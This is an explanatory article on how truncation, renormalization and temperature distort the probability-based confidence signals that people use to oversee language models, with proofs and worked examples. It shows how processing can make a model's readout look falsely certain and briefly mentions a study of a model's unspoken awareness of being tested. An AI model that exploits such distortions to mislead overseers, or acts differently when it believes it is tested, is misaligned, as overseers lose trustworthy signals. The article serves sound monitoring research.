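# How Truncation and Temperature Distort the Confidence Signals Used to Oversee Language Models

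## What is a confidence readout, and where do truncation and temperature enter?

A large language model writes text by giving a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. People who oversee these models often use the probabilities to gauge how sure the model is. The model looks more certain when nearly all the probability is on one continuation than when it is spread over dozens. A confidence readout is any number computed from these probabilities and interpreted as a measure of how sure the model is.

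Software usually changes the probabilities before the overseer sees them. It may keep only the few most likely words, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, or sharpen or flatten the whole set with a setting called temperature. All three change the readout but not the scores the model computed.

### From scores to probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Colosseum" takes four of them in the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. A model's full set of tokens is its vocabulary, and Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size at somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then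 turns logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v,

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

The result, p, is the next-token distribution. Most interfaces report it as logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, so a logprob of 0 means 100% and one of −0.69 means about 50%.

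Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The logits below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a real vocabulary. The next few paragraphs define the operations shown in the last two columns.

| Token | Logit | Probability p | Top two kept, rescaled | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 63.6% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
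| Sydney | 3 | 23.4% | 26.9% | 11.7% |
| Melbourne | 2 | 8.6% | – | 1.6% |
| a | 1 | 3.2% | – | 0.2% |
| located | 0 | 1.2% | – | 0.03% |

To produce text, a program called the decoder draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, on which each token has a segment as long as its probability.

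### Truncation, renormalization and temperature

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, and the small probabilities of thousands of implausible tokens add up. If these tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the decoder is almost certain to draw at least one of them over 500 steps, and all later text builds on it. Truncation addresses this by keeping a set of likely tokens and discarding the rest. It was designed to improve text quality, without the measurement of certainty in mind.

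Three truncation rules are common. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, however small their probabilities. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps three tokens, because Canberra and Sydney together reach only 87.1%. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff in the example is 6.4%, which keeps the same three tokens.

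*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) writes all these rules in one form. Each rule selects a set of tokens to keep and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The decoder then renormalizes by dividing the kept probabilities by their total, called the retained mass, a. This gives a new distribution q, with q(v) = p(v)/a for each kept token v. The removed probability is called the missing mass, ε = 1 − a. Keeping the top two tokens in the table leaves a = 0.871 and ε = 0.129, and raises Canberra from 63.6% to 73.1%. If a rule keeps only one token, q gives it 100%, however low its original probability was.

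Temperature instead divides every logit by a number T before softmax is applied. A T below 1 widens the gaps between logits and sharpens the distribution, while a T above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens it. Canberra's probability is 86.5% at T = 0.5 and 42.9% at T = 2. Temperature doesn't remove any tokens or change their ranking. From here on, a token's raw probability means its probability at T = 1, before any truncation or renormalization.

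Temperature can also change how many tokens truncation keeps. Aboulalaâ notes that the conventional order is temperature, then top-k, then top-p, then renormalization, so a truncation rule acts on probabilities that temperature has already changed. In the five-token toy example, top-p at 0.9 keeps two tokens at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and four at T = 2.

### Common readouts, and what it means for one to be right

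The simplest readout is the top-1 probability, the share that goes to the likeliest token (63.6% for Canberra). The margin is the gap between the likeliest token and the runner-up, here 40.2 percentage points. Shannon entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the toy distribution has an entropy of 1.00, out of a possible 1.61.

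Answers usually have more than one token, so analysts combine these numbers across the answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes one method, which is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of model-written code, lists other methods, including taking the lowest token probability in the response and averaging the margin across positions.

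These readouts do not all measure the same thing. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "confidence" for the estimated probability that one specific answer is correct, and "uncertainty" for the spread of belief over all possible answers. By these definitions, top-1 probability is closer to confidence and entropy is closer to uncertainty. The distinction matters here because a measure of one token requires only that token's raw probability, while a measure of spread also requires the probabilities of the other tokens, including those that truncation removes.

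Whether to trust a readout depends on its calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them should be correct. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as the expected difference between confidence and accuracy. To estimate it, analysts sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 90%, but only 45 of those 60 (75%) are right, a gap of 15 percentage points. The other 40 have an average confidence of 60%, and 24 of them (60%) are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or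 9 percentage points.

Real gaps can be much wider. For models that reason at length before answering, *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) reports average ECEs of 32.7% to 42.4% for standard methods that use the probabilities of the full sequence. A cruder signal, the number of tokens on which two models strongly disagree, lowered the average ECE to 13.0%. So token probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness even before truncation and temperature distort them further.

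### Readouts from inside the model

A lens gives a similar kind of readout from partway through the computation. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer updates a long list of numbers, the activation at that position. Normally the model converts activations into scores over the vocabulary only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier, which gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual display, a grid of layers against positions in the text, where each cell shows the top token and one number, such as its probability or the entropy. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which first corrects for the average effect of the later layers on an activation. It picks out words that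 the model is disposed to produce now or later in the text. Its users sort the scores and look at the top few entries, which is also truncation. A lens readout is a distribution over the same vocabulary as the model's output, but its confidence is on a different scale.

### Why overseers use confidence at all

Confidence readouts are attractive mostly because they take little extra computation. The probabilities are a by-product of generating the text, so a confidence check needs no second model and no repeated sampling. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, trained a small network to flag likely hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) from only the 20 highest logprobs at each position. Developers can also use a confidence score to choose which outputs a person reviews. OpenAI's developer tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) has a model sort news headlines into four categories,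 and suggests accepting the headlines whose probability clears a threshold and sending the rest for manual review. The model gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% for a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, compared with practically 100% for its answers on two plainer headlines.

An overseer can also use a lens to see when a model settles on an answer. Lincroft and colleagues write that early layers often give words that seem unrelated to the prompt, and that later layers converge on the final output. A lens can also be used to study things that a model's text leaves out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) added up the probability that the Jacobian lens gave to chosen groups of tokens, then tested how well the totals predicted the behavior of a model built to study unspoken awareness of being tested. The evidence in this case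 is the total probability, so anything that rescales the probabilities directly affects it.

High confidence does not prove that an answer is right. In an OpenAI tutorial, a model is asked whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer certain questions. For two questions that the article only partly covers, the model answered "False" to one with 99.14% probability and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI advises validating confidence thresholds on the task at hand before relying on them.

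### Four points where the distribution can change

Between the model's logits and the number an overseer sees, there are four points at which someone or something can alter the distribution.

The decoder's sampling settings act first. Temperature and truncation affect which token the decoder draws, but whether they also affect the reported probabilities depends on the software. According to its *v1 guide*, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, by default computes logprobs from the model's raw output, before applying temperature. The reported values can therefore differ from the probabilities used to draw the token. An operator can change one setting to report the processed values instead, and the two kinds of values look alike.

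The interface then returns only a short list of logprobs. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a maximum of 20 top logprobs per position. If the token in the text falls outside the top 20, the interface reports its logprob as −9999.0, a placeholder that, read literally, amounts to zero probability. Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, designed their error detector for this kind of limit, with about ten logprobs per token. When the list contains raw probabilities, they add up to less than one, and subtracting their sum from one gives the missing mass.

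The analyst can then erase that gap by renormalizing. In OpenAI's tutorial, a model completes the sentence "My least favorite TV show is". The three returned candidates have probabilities of 61.94%, 17.75% and 5.08%, which total 84.77%. Dividing by that total would raise the leading candidate to 73.1%. The tutorial doesn't renormalize, but the step is common in research code. Shapiro and colleagues include the entropy of the renormalized top 20 among their detector's inputs. *The First Token Knows* (2026) renormalizes the top 100 probabilities at the first meaningful token of an answer and converts their entropy into a score from 0 to 1. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out that when an interface returns only one candidate, the renormalized entropy is always zero, so it no longer measures the model's confidence.

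An overseer may also restrict the distribution to a fixed set of answer labels, for example by asking a yes-or-no question and comparing only "yes" with "no". This resembles top-k with k = 2, except that the labels need not be likely tokens. If "yes" has a raw probability of 6% and "no" has 2%, because the model was likely to start with another word, the restricted readout is 75% "yes". In a method called p(True), the model judges its own answer, and the score is the probability of the token "True". *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* uses the raw probability, but an analyst could instead divide it by the sum for "True" and "False" and report a higher number under the same name. The analyst must also decide whether different tokens with the same spelling count toward one label. In OpenAI's headline example, "Technology" appears twice in one list, as two different tokens that look identical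 in print.

Differences in apparent certainty can come from the model or from the processing applied to its output. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which they come entirely from processing. The prompt describes a rainbow as the result of "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of", and the raw probability of "light" as the next token is 98.3%. At temperature 3 it falls to 34.4%. Top-p then raises it to 38.2%. Using min-p instead of top-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight" and raises the probability of "light" from 34.4% to 80.9%. All four figures come from the same logits, but someone who receives only the 80.9% cannot tell whether it came from this model or from a less certain one that gave "light" a raw probability of 80.9%.

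## Why does cutting the tail make a model look more certain?

Truncation makes a model look more certain because it discards the tokens that represented the model's remaining uncertainty, and renormalization then adds their probability to the tokens that stay. The top-1 probability rises because renormalization divides it by the retained mass, which is less than 1. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, but it also falls as long as the rule keeps the most likely tokens, whatever the model, the prompt or the shape of the distribution.

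Entropies in this section are in bits (base-2 logarithms). A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and an even choice among 50,000 tokens has 15.6. The five-token example about the capital of Australia has 1.44 bits, or 1.00 using natural logarithms.

### The proof

To compare how concentrated two distributions are, one can sort each from its most to its least likely token and add up the probabilities from the top. *Tight Bounds on the Rényi Entropy via Majorization* (Sason, 2018) gives the standard definition: one distribution majorizes another if its running total is at least as large at every step. If one distribution has fewer tokens, zeros fill the empty places. A distribution with all its probability on one token majorizes every other distribution, and every distribution majorizes the uniform distribution over the same tokens.

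In the Australian example, keeping only Canberra and Sydney gives these running totals:

| Tokens added up | Full distribution p | Top two kept, renormalized (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ be the token probabilities under p, and suppose the truncation rule, whichever it is, keeps the first k tokens. Their total probability is the retained mass a, and q gives each of them probability pᵢ/a. Let P(m) be the sum of the first m probabilities under p.

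1. For m up to k, the running total under q is P(m)/a. Because a is below 1, this is larger than P(m).
2. For m above k, the running total under q has already reached 1, and P(m) cannot exceed 1.

So q majorizes p. The proof assumes only that the kept tokens are the k most likely. This holds for top-k, top-p and min-p, although k varies by position under top-p and min-p.

Majorization settles the direction for a whole family of entropies. The Rényi entropy of order α is

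H_α(p) = log(Σ p(v)^α) / (1 − α).

The order α sets how much weight the most likely tokens get. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. At order 2 it gives collision entropy, −log Σ p(v)², where the sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. At infinite order it becomes min-entropy, −log p₁, which depends only on the top token's probability. Sason cites the known result that every Rényi entropy of positive order is Schur-concave, meaning that if one distribution majorizes another, the first cannot have higher entropy.

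If q majorizes p, a series of small transfers leads from p to q, each moving some probability from a less likely token to a more likely one. For α above 1, the curve x^α gets steeper as x grows, so the more likely token's term grows by more than the less likely token's term shrinks, and the sum Σ p(v)^α rises. The factor 1/(1 − α) is negative, so the entropy falls. For α between 0 and 1, the curve gets flatter as x grows, so the sum falls. The factor is now positive, so the entropy falls again. Shannon entropy also falls with each transfer. If truncation removes any probability, each of these entropies falls strictly.

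Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, proved the Shannon case by a different route. They show that removing the least likely token lowers the entropy, then repeat the step until only the kept tokens are left. Entropy is the average surprise, where a token's surprise is −log p(v). The least likely token has the highest surprise, so removing it cannot raise the average. Rescaling then makes every remaining token more probable and so less surprising.

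They list this entropy reduction as one of three properties that top-k, top-p and low-temperature sampling share, and their experiments suggest that it helps explain why these methods produce readable text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on news articles and built a sampler that adjusts the distribution at each step to a fixed target entropy, which sometimes means raising the entropy. This sampler produced significantly worse text than the other three methods.

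*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026), a study of models trained on their own output, proves the result for collision entropy and separates the effect of selecting likely tokens from the effect of rescaling their probabilities. The average probability of a token drawn from p is the collision probability, 46.8% in the Australian example. If we count only draws that land on kept tokens, the average rises to 52.8%. It can never fall, because kept tokens are at least as likely as discarded ones. Renormalization then divides by a once more, which raises the figure to 60.7%, the collision probability under q. Collision entropy therefore falls from 1.09 bits to 0.72.

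Truncation lowers the entropy at each position, and so the average across positions, but it may not lower the entropy of the pooled distribution, which is the average of the distributions at all positions. Suppose ten positions each give 40% to "the" and 60% to a word that appears at no other position. The pooled distribution has an entropy of 2.96 bits. If truncation keeps only the top token at each position, "the" disappears and the pooled distribution becomes an even split over ten words, which raises its entropy to 3.32 bits. Srivastava found a large gap between single-position and pooled entropy in an open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, run at a temperature of 0.1 on 200 passages from books. The mean collision probability at single positions corresponded to 0.14 bits, while the pooled distribution had 5.65 bits, because the model was nearly certain of different tokens in different places.

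### A ceiling on what remains

Truncation to k tokens also limits how uncertain a model can appear. The uniform distribution over k tokens has Rényi entropy log k at every order, and every distribution on those tokens majorizes it, so no Rényi entropy after top-k can exceed log k. Srivastava proves this for collision entropy and notes that the limit holds however the probability is reshaped within the kept set, including by a change of temperature. The kept set must stay fixed, because a higher temperature applied before top-p can let in more tokens and raise the limit.

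A renormalized list of 20 tokens can have at most 4.32 bits of entropy, even if the model was evenly split among 50,000 tokens and so had 15.6 bits. *From Tokens to Semantics* noted that one-candidate lists have zero entropy, which is the same ceiling at k = 1, since log 1 = 0.

To illustrate the loss from truncation, Srivastava uses a model that gives 1% to each of 100 tokens. Keeping 20 of them and renormalizing gives 5% to each. This lowers the entropy from log₂ 100 (6.64 bits) to log₂ 20 (4.32 bits), a drop of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The output still looks like an even split among fewer options, and a reader can't tell from the 20 rescaled probabilities that 80 equally likely tokens are missing.

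The theorem applies to any distribution, including one that is already truncated, so cutting a top-20 list to its top five and renormalizing lowers the entropy again. An overseer who measures the same model's entropy with five candidates and with 20 will therefore find that it looks more certain with five, at every position where the extra 15 candidates have any probability.

### Where the missing entropy goes

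We can calculate the size of the fall exactly by treating the draw of a token as two stages. The first stage chooses the kept set with probability 1 − ε or the tail with probability ε, where ε is the missing mass. The second stage picks a token from the chosen group, using q for the kept set and the distribution t(v) = p(v)/ε for the tail.

A kept token has p(v) = (1 − ε)q(v), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The kept tokens therefore contribute

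−Σ p(v) log p(v) = −(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)H(q).

In the same way, the tail contributes −ε log ε + εH(t). Adding the two, and writing h(ε) for the binary entropy −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε), gives

H(p) = h(ε) + (1 − ε)H(q) + εH(t).

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the next token is in the kept set. The second is the uncertainty among kept tokens, weighted by their total probability, and the third is the uncertainty within the tail, weighted by the tail's probability. In the Australian example the terms are 0.556, 0.731 and 0.155 bits, for a total of 1.44. After renormalization, the readout is H(q) alone, 0.84 bits. It omits the first and third terms and counts the uncertainty among kept tokens at full weight.

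Subtracting H(q) from both sides gives the loss:

H(p) − H(q) = h(ε) + ε(H(t) − H(q)).

The missing mass is enough to calculate h(ε) exactly, but H(t) depends on how the discarded probability was spread out, which the truncated list doesn't show. H(t) is zero if all of the tail's probability is on one token, and 15.6 bits if it is spread evenly over 49,980 tokens. Two positions can therefore have the same kept tokens and missing mass but very different entropies. The third term is often small when ε is small, but a wide tail can offset the small weight.

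### How far q is from p

Two common measures of the distance between distributions take a very simple form here. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), the average log ratio between the two probabilities of a token drawn from q. On the kept set the ratio q(v)/p(v) is always 1/a, so the average is

KL(q‖p) = log(1/a) = −log a.

Under Sason's definitions, the Rényi divergence of q from p is −log a at every order, because q/p equals 1/a for every kept token and a constant has the same average under any weighting. Min-entropy also falls by exactly −log a, since p₁ becomes p₁/a. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), is infinite because q gives zero probability to tokens that have positive probability under p.

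The second measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event. Truncation adds 1 − a, or ε, to the total probability of the kept tokens and removes ε from the tail, so the distance is half of 2ε, which is the missing mass ε. Truncation therefore changes the probability of any statement about the next token by at most ε.

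In the Australian example, the KL divergence is 0.20 bits and the total variation distance is 0.129. Both depend only on how much probability the rule removed, not on how many tokens shared it, so neither reliably indicates how much entropy was lost. For the 100 equal tokens, the divergence and the entropy loss happen to be equal, at log₂ 5 bits, but they can differ widely, as the two positions at the end of this section show.

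### Why it matters which tokens are kept

The formulas for the split and the two distances hold for any kept set, but entropy does not fall for every kept set. For example, the distribution (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.57 bits. Discarding the first token changes the other two to (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Srivastava uses these numbers to show that the theorem fails for collision entropy without its condition on the kept tokens, since collision entropy rises from 0.295 to 1 bit.

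Truncation raises the entropy here because the discarded part is a single token with no entropy of its own, while the kept part has one bit. With ε = 0.9 and h(ε) = 0.47 bits, the formula gives a loss of 0.47 + 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.43 bits.

Truncation can raise entropy even when it keeps the top token. Suppose two tokens have 45% each and another thousand share the remaining 10% evenly. If a rule discards only the second token, the entropy rises from 2.37 to 2.50 bits because the diffuse tail now has a larger share of the probability. The top-1 probability also rises, from 45% to 82%. The same cut therefore makes the model look more certain by top-1 probability but less certain by entropy.

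Some rules in practical use can remove likely tokens. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) proposed keeping the tokens whose surprise is closest to the distribution's entropy, until their total probability reaches a threshold. The idea is that people tend to choose words that are neither too predictable nor too surprising. When the model is fairly certain, the rule mostly keeps the top tokens. When it is uncertain, the top token may be too predictable to qualify. Suppose one token has 40% and 120 others have 0.5% each. The entropy is 5.12 bits. The top token's surprise is 1.32 bits, and each other token's is 7.64 bits, which is closer to the entropy. With a threshold of 0.2, which Meister and colleagues tested, the rule keeps about 40 of the unlikely tokens and drops the top one. The entropy rises to about 5.3 bits, and the largest probability falls to about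 2.5%.

Restricting a model to fixed answer labels can also raise the entropy. In the earlier yes-or-no example, "yes" had a raw probability of 6% and "no" had 2%. If the other 92% was on a single opening word such as "The", the full distribution had an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the restricted pair has 0.81. The first figure measures uncertainty about how the reply begins, and the second measures uncertainty between the two labels. The theorem about top tokens does not determine which will be larger.

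Nadeem and colleagues tested how much text quality depends on keeping the most likely token. One of their samplers discards tokens at random, regardless of rank, but always keeps the most likely one. It performed as well as the standard methods. When they let it discard the most likely token too, the text became much worse.

### What the classical results on variance add

Statisticians have long studied the similar question of whether a numerical variable becomes less uncertain when it is known to lie in some interval. They usually measure uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. One would expect the variance to fall, and for many familiar distributions it does. Chen (2011), in *A Partial Order on Uncertainty and Information*, credits Mailhot (1987) with the main result, that shrinking the interval never raises the variance if the density is log-concave. A density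 is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upward, which is true of the normal and double exponential distributions, among others.

Simulations in *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (2026) agree with the theorem. Truncation reduced the variance of samples from Beta, Gaussian, Laplace and quartic distributions in every run shown. This is weak evidence about distributions in general, since the theorem already covers Gaussian and Laplace distributions, whose densities are log-concave.

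Outside such families, the variance can rise. *Uncertainty and the Conditional Variance* (Chen, van Eeden and Zidek, 2010) gives an example of a variable that equals 2 with high probability and otherwise equals 0 or 1 with equal chances. If the probability of 2 is 0.9, the variance is 0.2275. Learning that the value is below 1.5 rules out 2 and leaves 0 and 1 equally likely, which raises the variance to 0.25. The three probabilities are the same as in the entropy example, and so is the cause. The interval removes a large, concentrated part of the distribution and keeps a small, spread-out part.

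For a normal variable, however, Chen and colleagues prove that narrowing an interval centered on zero always reduces the variance, even if the variable's mean lies outside the interval. Neither theorem follows from the other, because the classical theorem restricts the shape of the distribution and lets the interval fall almost anywhere, while the theorem for tokens restricts only which tokens the rule keeps.

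Variance can't be applied directly to tokens, because "Sydney" minus "Canberra" is not a number. Chen's version for Shannon information has the same limit, since it concerns the difference between two independent draws. But the classical approach works if each token is replaced by its rank, with 1 for the most likely. Probabilities never increase with rank, and top-k keeps only ranks 1 to k. Chen shows that when a density decreases from its starting point, cutting off the upper end always lowers the variance, and the argument extends to whole numbers. In the Australian example, keeping only the top two tokens lowers the variance of the rank from 0.75 to 0.20. Removing the most likely token can raise the variance, as when discarding rank 1 from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) raises it from 0.2275 to 0.25. Entropy likewise never rises when the least likely tokens are cut, but can rise when the most likely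 are.

### Truncation can reverse which position looks more certain

Truncation lowers entropy by different amounts at different positions, depending on the tail. A position with a lot of uncertainty in its tail can lose nearly all its entropy while another loses none, so an overseer can't reliably use the truncated entropies to rank positions from most to least certain.

Consider two positions in a text, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. At position A, one token has a probability of 0.5 and the other 49,999 share the remaining 0.5 evenly, at about 0.001% each. At position B, three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rest have so little that they can count as zero. Top-20 truncation followed by renormalization gives:

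| Readout | A, full | B, full | A, top 20 | B, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probability | 50% | 60% | 99.96% | 60% |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 8.80 | 1.30 | 0.0065 | 1.30 |
| Collision entropy (bits) | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.0011 | 1.12 |
| Min-entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.0005 | 0.74 |

On the full distributions, all four readouts rank B as more certain. B majorizes A, so every Rényi entropy of positive order gives the same ranking. After truncation, all four readouts rank A as more certain by a wide margin. Truncation doesn't change B because its three tokens fit within the 20. At A, the 19 surviving runners-up have only 0.019% of the probability between them, so the top token has almost all the probability after rescaling.

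Of A's 8.80 bits of entropy, about 1.00 came from uncertainty over whether the next token would be in the kept set, which was close to an even chance. Another 7.80 came from the tail, and 0.003 came from the choice among the 20 kept tokens. Renormalization removed the first two parts, which contained almost all the uncertainty. The KL divergence between A's truncated and full distributions is only 1.0 bit, far less than the 8.8 bits of entropy lost.

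Nadeem and colleagues prove that truncation preserves the order of the tokens within each position, along with the relative spacing of the kept tokens' log-probabilities. It may not preserve comparisons between positions, because each position's rescaling factor depends on its retained mass. That factor is 1 at B and almost 2 at A.

The margin between the top two tokens, a common readout, ranks A as more certain than B even on raw probabilities, unlike the other measures. The margin is 50 percentage points at A and 30 at B. It leaves out every token below second place, including the tail that makes A uncertain by the other measures. Truncation widens A's margin to 99.96 points but does not change the ranking.

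A longer list helps little until it is very long. With the top 100 tokens, A's renormalized entropy is 0.03 bits, and with the top 1,000 it is 0.33. The list needs about 4,100 tokens before A looks less certain than B again. The choice of truncation rule matters more than the length of the list. Top-p at 0.9 has to keep about 40,000 tokens at A to reach its threshold, which leaves an entropy of 7.8 bits. At B it keeps two tokens and leaves 0.92 bits, so A still looks less certain. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 discards every token at A except the most likely one, which reduces the entropy to zero. Top-p limits how much probability can be removed, but top-k and min-p do not.

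Position A is an artificial extreme because a real model's tail is never perfectly even. But the entropy ranking can reverse with much less than half of the probability in the tail. If the top token has 93% and the other 49,999 share 7% evenly, the full entropy is 1.46 bits, still above B's 1.30, and top-20 truncation reduces it to less than 0.001. Real models can have tails heavier than 7%. In one of Srivastava's experiments, the model began with an average of 22.6% of its probability outside the 50 most likely tokens.

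## What does temperature do to apparent certainty?

Temperature removes no tokens, but it can change a confidence readout as much as truncation does. Dividing every logit by T before the softmax has the same effect as raising each raw probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that dividing the logits by T always gives the same result as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling, so anyone with the full set of probabilities can apply a temperature without the logits. Anyone who knows the temperature can also undo it by raising the tempered probabilities to the power T and rescaling. Truncation can't be undone this way, because a probability of zero stays zero.

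Three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.30 bits. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.86 bits. At T = 2, the original probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the entropy rises to 1.50 bits, close to the three-token maximum of 1.58.

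### Why entropy rises with temperature

The calculus is simpler with natural logarithms and the inverse temperature β = 1/T. Let Z(β) = Σ exp(βz(v)) be the softmax denominator, and let E[z] and Var(z) be the mean and variance of the logit z(v) when token v is drawn from the tempered distribution.

1. The log-probability of a token is βz(v) − log Z. Entropy is the average of its negative, so H = log Z − βE[z].
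2. Differentiating log Z with respect to β gives E[z].
3. Differentiating E[z] with respect to β gives Var(z).

The product rule then gives

dH/dβ = E[z] − E[z] − β Var(z) = −β Var(z).

Variance is never negative, so entropy falls as β rises and therefore rises with T. The slope is dH/dT = Var(z)/T³, which is zero only if all the logits are equal and the distribution is uniform. In the example about the capital of Australia, the variance at T = 1 is 0.75, and lowering T to 0.9 reduces the entropy from 1.00 to 0.92 nats (1.44 to 1.33 bits).

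Srivastava proves that collision entropy also rises with temperature. The derivative of Σ p(v)² with respect to the inverse temperature β is twice the covariance between a token's probability and its logit. More likely tokens have higher logits, so the covariance is positive, and collision entropy rises strictly with T unless all the logits are equal. Collision entropy approaches log m as T approaches zero, where m is the number of tokens tied for the highest logit, and the logarithm of the vocabulary size as T grows without limit.

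Mattei and Loureiro cover the other orders of Rényi entropy with a result known since 1965, that a distribution at a lower temperature majorizes the same distribution at a higher one. Raising the temperature T therefore increases every Rényi entropy of positive order, including min-entropy, so the top-1 probability falls.

Temperature is, in one sense, the least disruptive way to change a model's apparent certainty. Among distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, provided that the original has a single most likely token and no zero probabilities. Cutting (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to its top two tokens and renormalizing gives an entropy of 0.92 bits and a divergence of 0.15 bits. A temperature of about 0.54 gives the same entropy with a divergence of 0.10 bits.

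### Temperature can also reverse a ranking

The slope formula implies that the same change in temperature affects entropy far more at some positions than at others. At position A, where one token has half the probability and 49,999 others share the rest evenly, the variance of the logits at T = 1 is 29.3. At position B, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is only 0.32. A small change in temperature from T = 1 therefore changes A's entropy about 90 times as much as B's.

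| Readout | A, T = 1 | B, T = 1 | A, T = 0.7 | B, T = 0.7 | A, T = 0.5 | B, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probability | 50% | 60% | 99.0% | 69.0% | 99.998% | 78.3% |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 8.80 | 1.30 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.0007 | 0.86 |

At T = 0.5, squaring makes each of A's tail probabilities negligible, and 49,999 of them add up to only 0.002%. A now looks far more certain than B, even though nothing has been truncated. The top-1 ranking has already reversed at T = 0.95, where A has 63.9% and B has 61.2%. The entropy ranking reverses just below T = 0.8.

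The theorems apply to one position with a fixed preceding text. For whole sequences, Mattei and Loureiro built a two-token counterexample. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. After a 1, the second token is also close to a coin flip, but after a 0 it is 99% predictable. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.55 to 1.52 bits, because more sequences begin with 0, which makes their second token predictable. The effect is small here, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real language models, but it shows that a higher temperature doesn't guarantee more varied text.

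### Tempering before or after truncation

When software applies both temperature and truncation, the result can depend on which comes first. Top-k keeps the same tokens either way, because temperature never changes their order. Top-nσ, which keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest, also keeps the same tokens, because dividing all logits by T scales the gaps between them and the standard deviation by the same factor.

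With top-p and min-p the order matters, because temperature changes which tokens pass the threshold. For min-p the dependence has an exact form. A fraction m applied after temperature T keeps the same tokens as a fraction of m^T applied before it, so 0.1 acts like 0.32 at T = 0.5 and like 0.01 at T = 2. The table shows the final probabilities for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at T = 0.5:

| Rule | Temperature first | Truncation first |
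|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Top-p, threshold 0.75 | 100% | 80%, 20% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 80%, 20% | 78%, 20%, 2% |

With top-p, the top token's final probability is 80% if truncation is applied before temperature and 100% if it is applied after. Applying temperature first raises the token to 78%, which is enough to pass the top-p threshold by itself, so truncation removes every other token.

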